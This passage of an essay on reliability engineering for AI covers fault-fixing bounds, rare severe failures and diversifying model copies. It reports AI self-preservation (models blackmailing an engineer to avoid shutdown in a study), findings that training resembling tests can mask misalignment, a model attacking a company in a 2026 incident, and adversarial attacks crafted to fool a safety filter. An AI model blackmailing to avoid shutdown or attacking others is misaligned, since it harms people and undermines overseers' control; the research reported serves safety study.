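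If one in 1,000 of those 1.2 billion combinations hides a fault, K is 1.2 million, and Bishop and Bloomfield's formula guarantees only that the failure rate after a million uses is below 44%, a bound too high to be useful. But a commenter replied that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and NIST's finding that one or two factors cause most software failures supports this.

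The formula also bounds the number of failures, but not the harm they do. Suppose a system has six faults, with rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on down to 1 in 100 million. Each fault does ten times as much damage per failure as the next most frequent one, so all six contribute equally to expected harm. After a million uses with perfect fixes, the failure rate falls about 2,400-fold on average, but expected harm falls by only 62%. Nearly all the remaining harm comes from the three rarest faults. If every failure did the same damage, expected harm would also fall about 2,400-fold.

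So fixing observed faults works well when rare failures are no worse than common ones, and poorly when they are much worse. Another commenter pointed out that large technology companies build very complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. Wentworth replied that this software is full of bugs, and that the companies would not have survived if one bug in 100 killed somebody.

Whether fixes remove useful warnings depends on what they fix. Small failures are informative only if they share a cause with large ones. One commenter asked why preventing small fires would hide the danger of a supervolcano, since the two are unrelated. If a developer corrects the way the office assistant misreads old sessions, both small and large mistakes may stop. Blocking only the deletions that customers complained about stops the complaints but leaves the cause in place.

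### Training on the test or on something different

Training can block a symptom in this way. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, models in fictional dilemmas sometimes took drastic actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

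Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the tests only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on examples so similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

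Training on three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma improved test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like conversations. The advice conversations look quite different from the tests, since the assistant is never tempted itself. The model trained on them also did better on the audits.

Besides variety, the quality of the answers clearly mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour went back up to 19%. They tested variety more directly by adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to simple training conversations, while keeping the users' requests the same. The tools were of no use for the tasks, but scores on the dilemma tests still improved slightly but significantly faster.

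A failure rate of 22% is also far from rare, so the study gives only indirect evidence about rare triggers. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company in one of the 2026 security incidents.

An earlier project had aimed at very rare failures from the start. In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research tried to stop a story-writing model from ever introducing an injury. They trained a filter to reject sentences that did so, paid people to write examples that fooled it, and trained it again on those examples, a method called *adversarial training*. The writers could see the filter's score as they worked, so they could tell when they were getting close, and another language model reworded their successful examples to produce more.

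In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were a little disappointing. The filter got better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on, but probably not many others, and its reliability on ordinary text didn't measurably improve. The models were weak by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. But Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern with test-like examples, where the gains were mostly close to the training data.

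### What it costs to make copies differ

Running different versions of a system can keep a single trigger or attack from making them all fail, but it leaves fewer uses of each version to learn from. Suppose a company has a million uses in total. With one version that has 100 faults, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit is 37 failures per million uses. With ten versions that each have 100 faults of their own and get 100,000 uses, the limit for each version is 368 per million.

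In the fleet of 1,000 copies where harm grew with the square of the number of failures, a roughly ninefold rise in the failure rate cancelled the benefit of having ten groups. Slower learning alone would therefore cancel it if the actual failure rates differ tenfold, as the limits do. The loss from slower learning is smaller if the versions share most of their faults and a fix for one works for all, but using such versions also gives less protection.

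A company can vary its copies in some ways and still learn almost as much about their faults. It can update them on different days, so that a faulty update doesn't reach them all at once, and keep the previous version ready to take over. It can also divide the copies among several storage services while running the same model everywhere. The model's faults still show up in the pooled record, although each service adds conditions that need testing. Running several different models is easier to justify when a mass failure would be disastrous, for example if every copy of a hospital's assistant gave the same dangerous advice on the same day.
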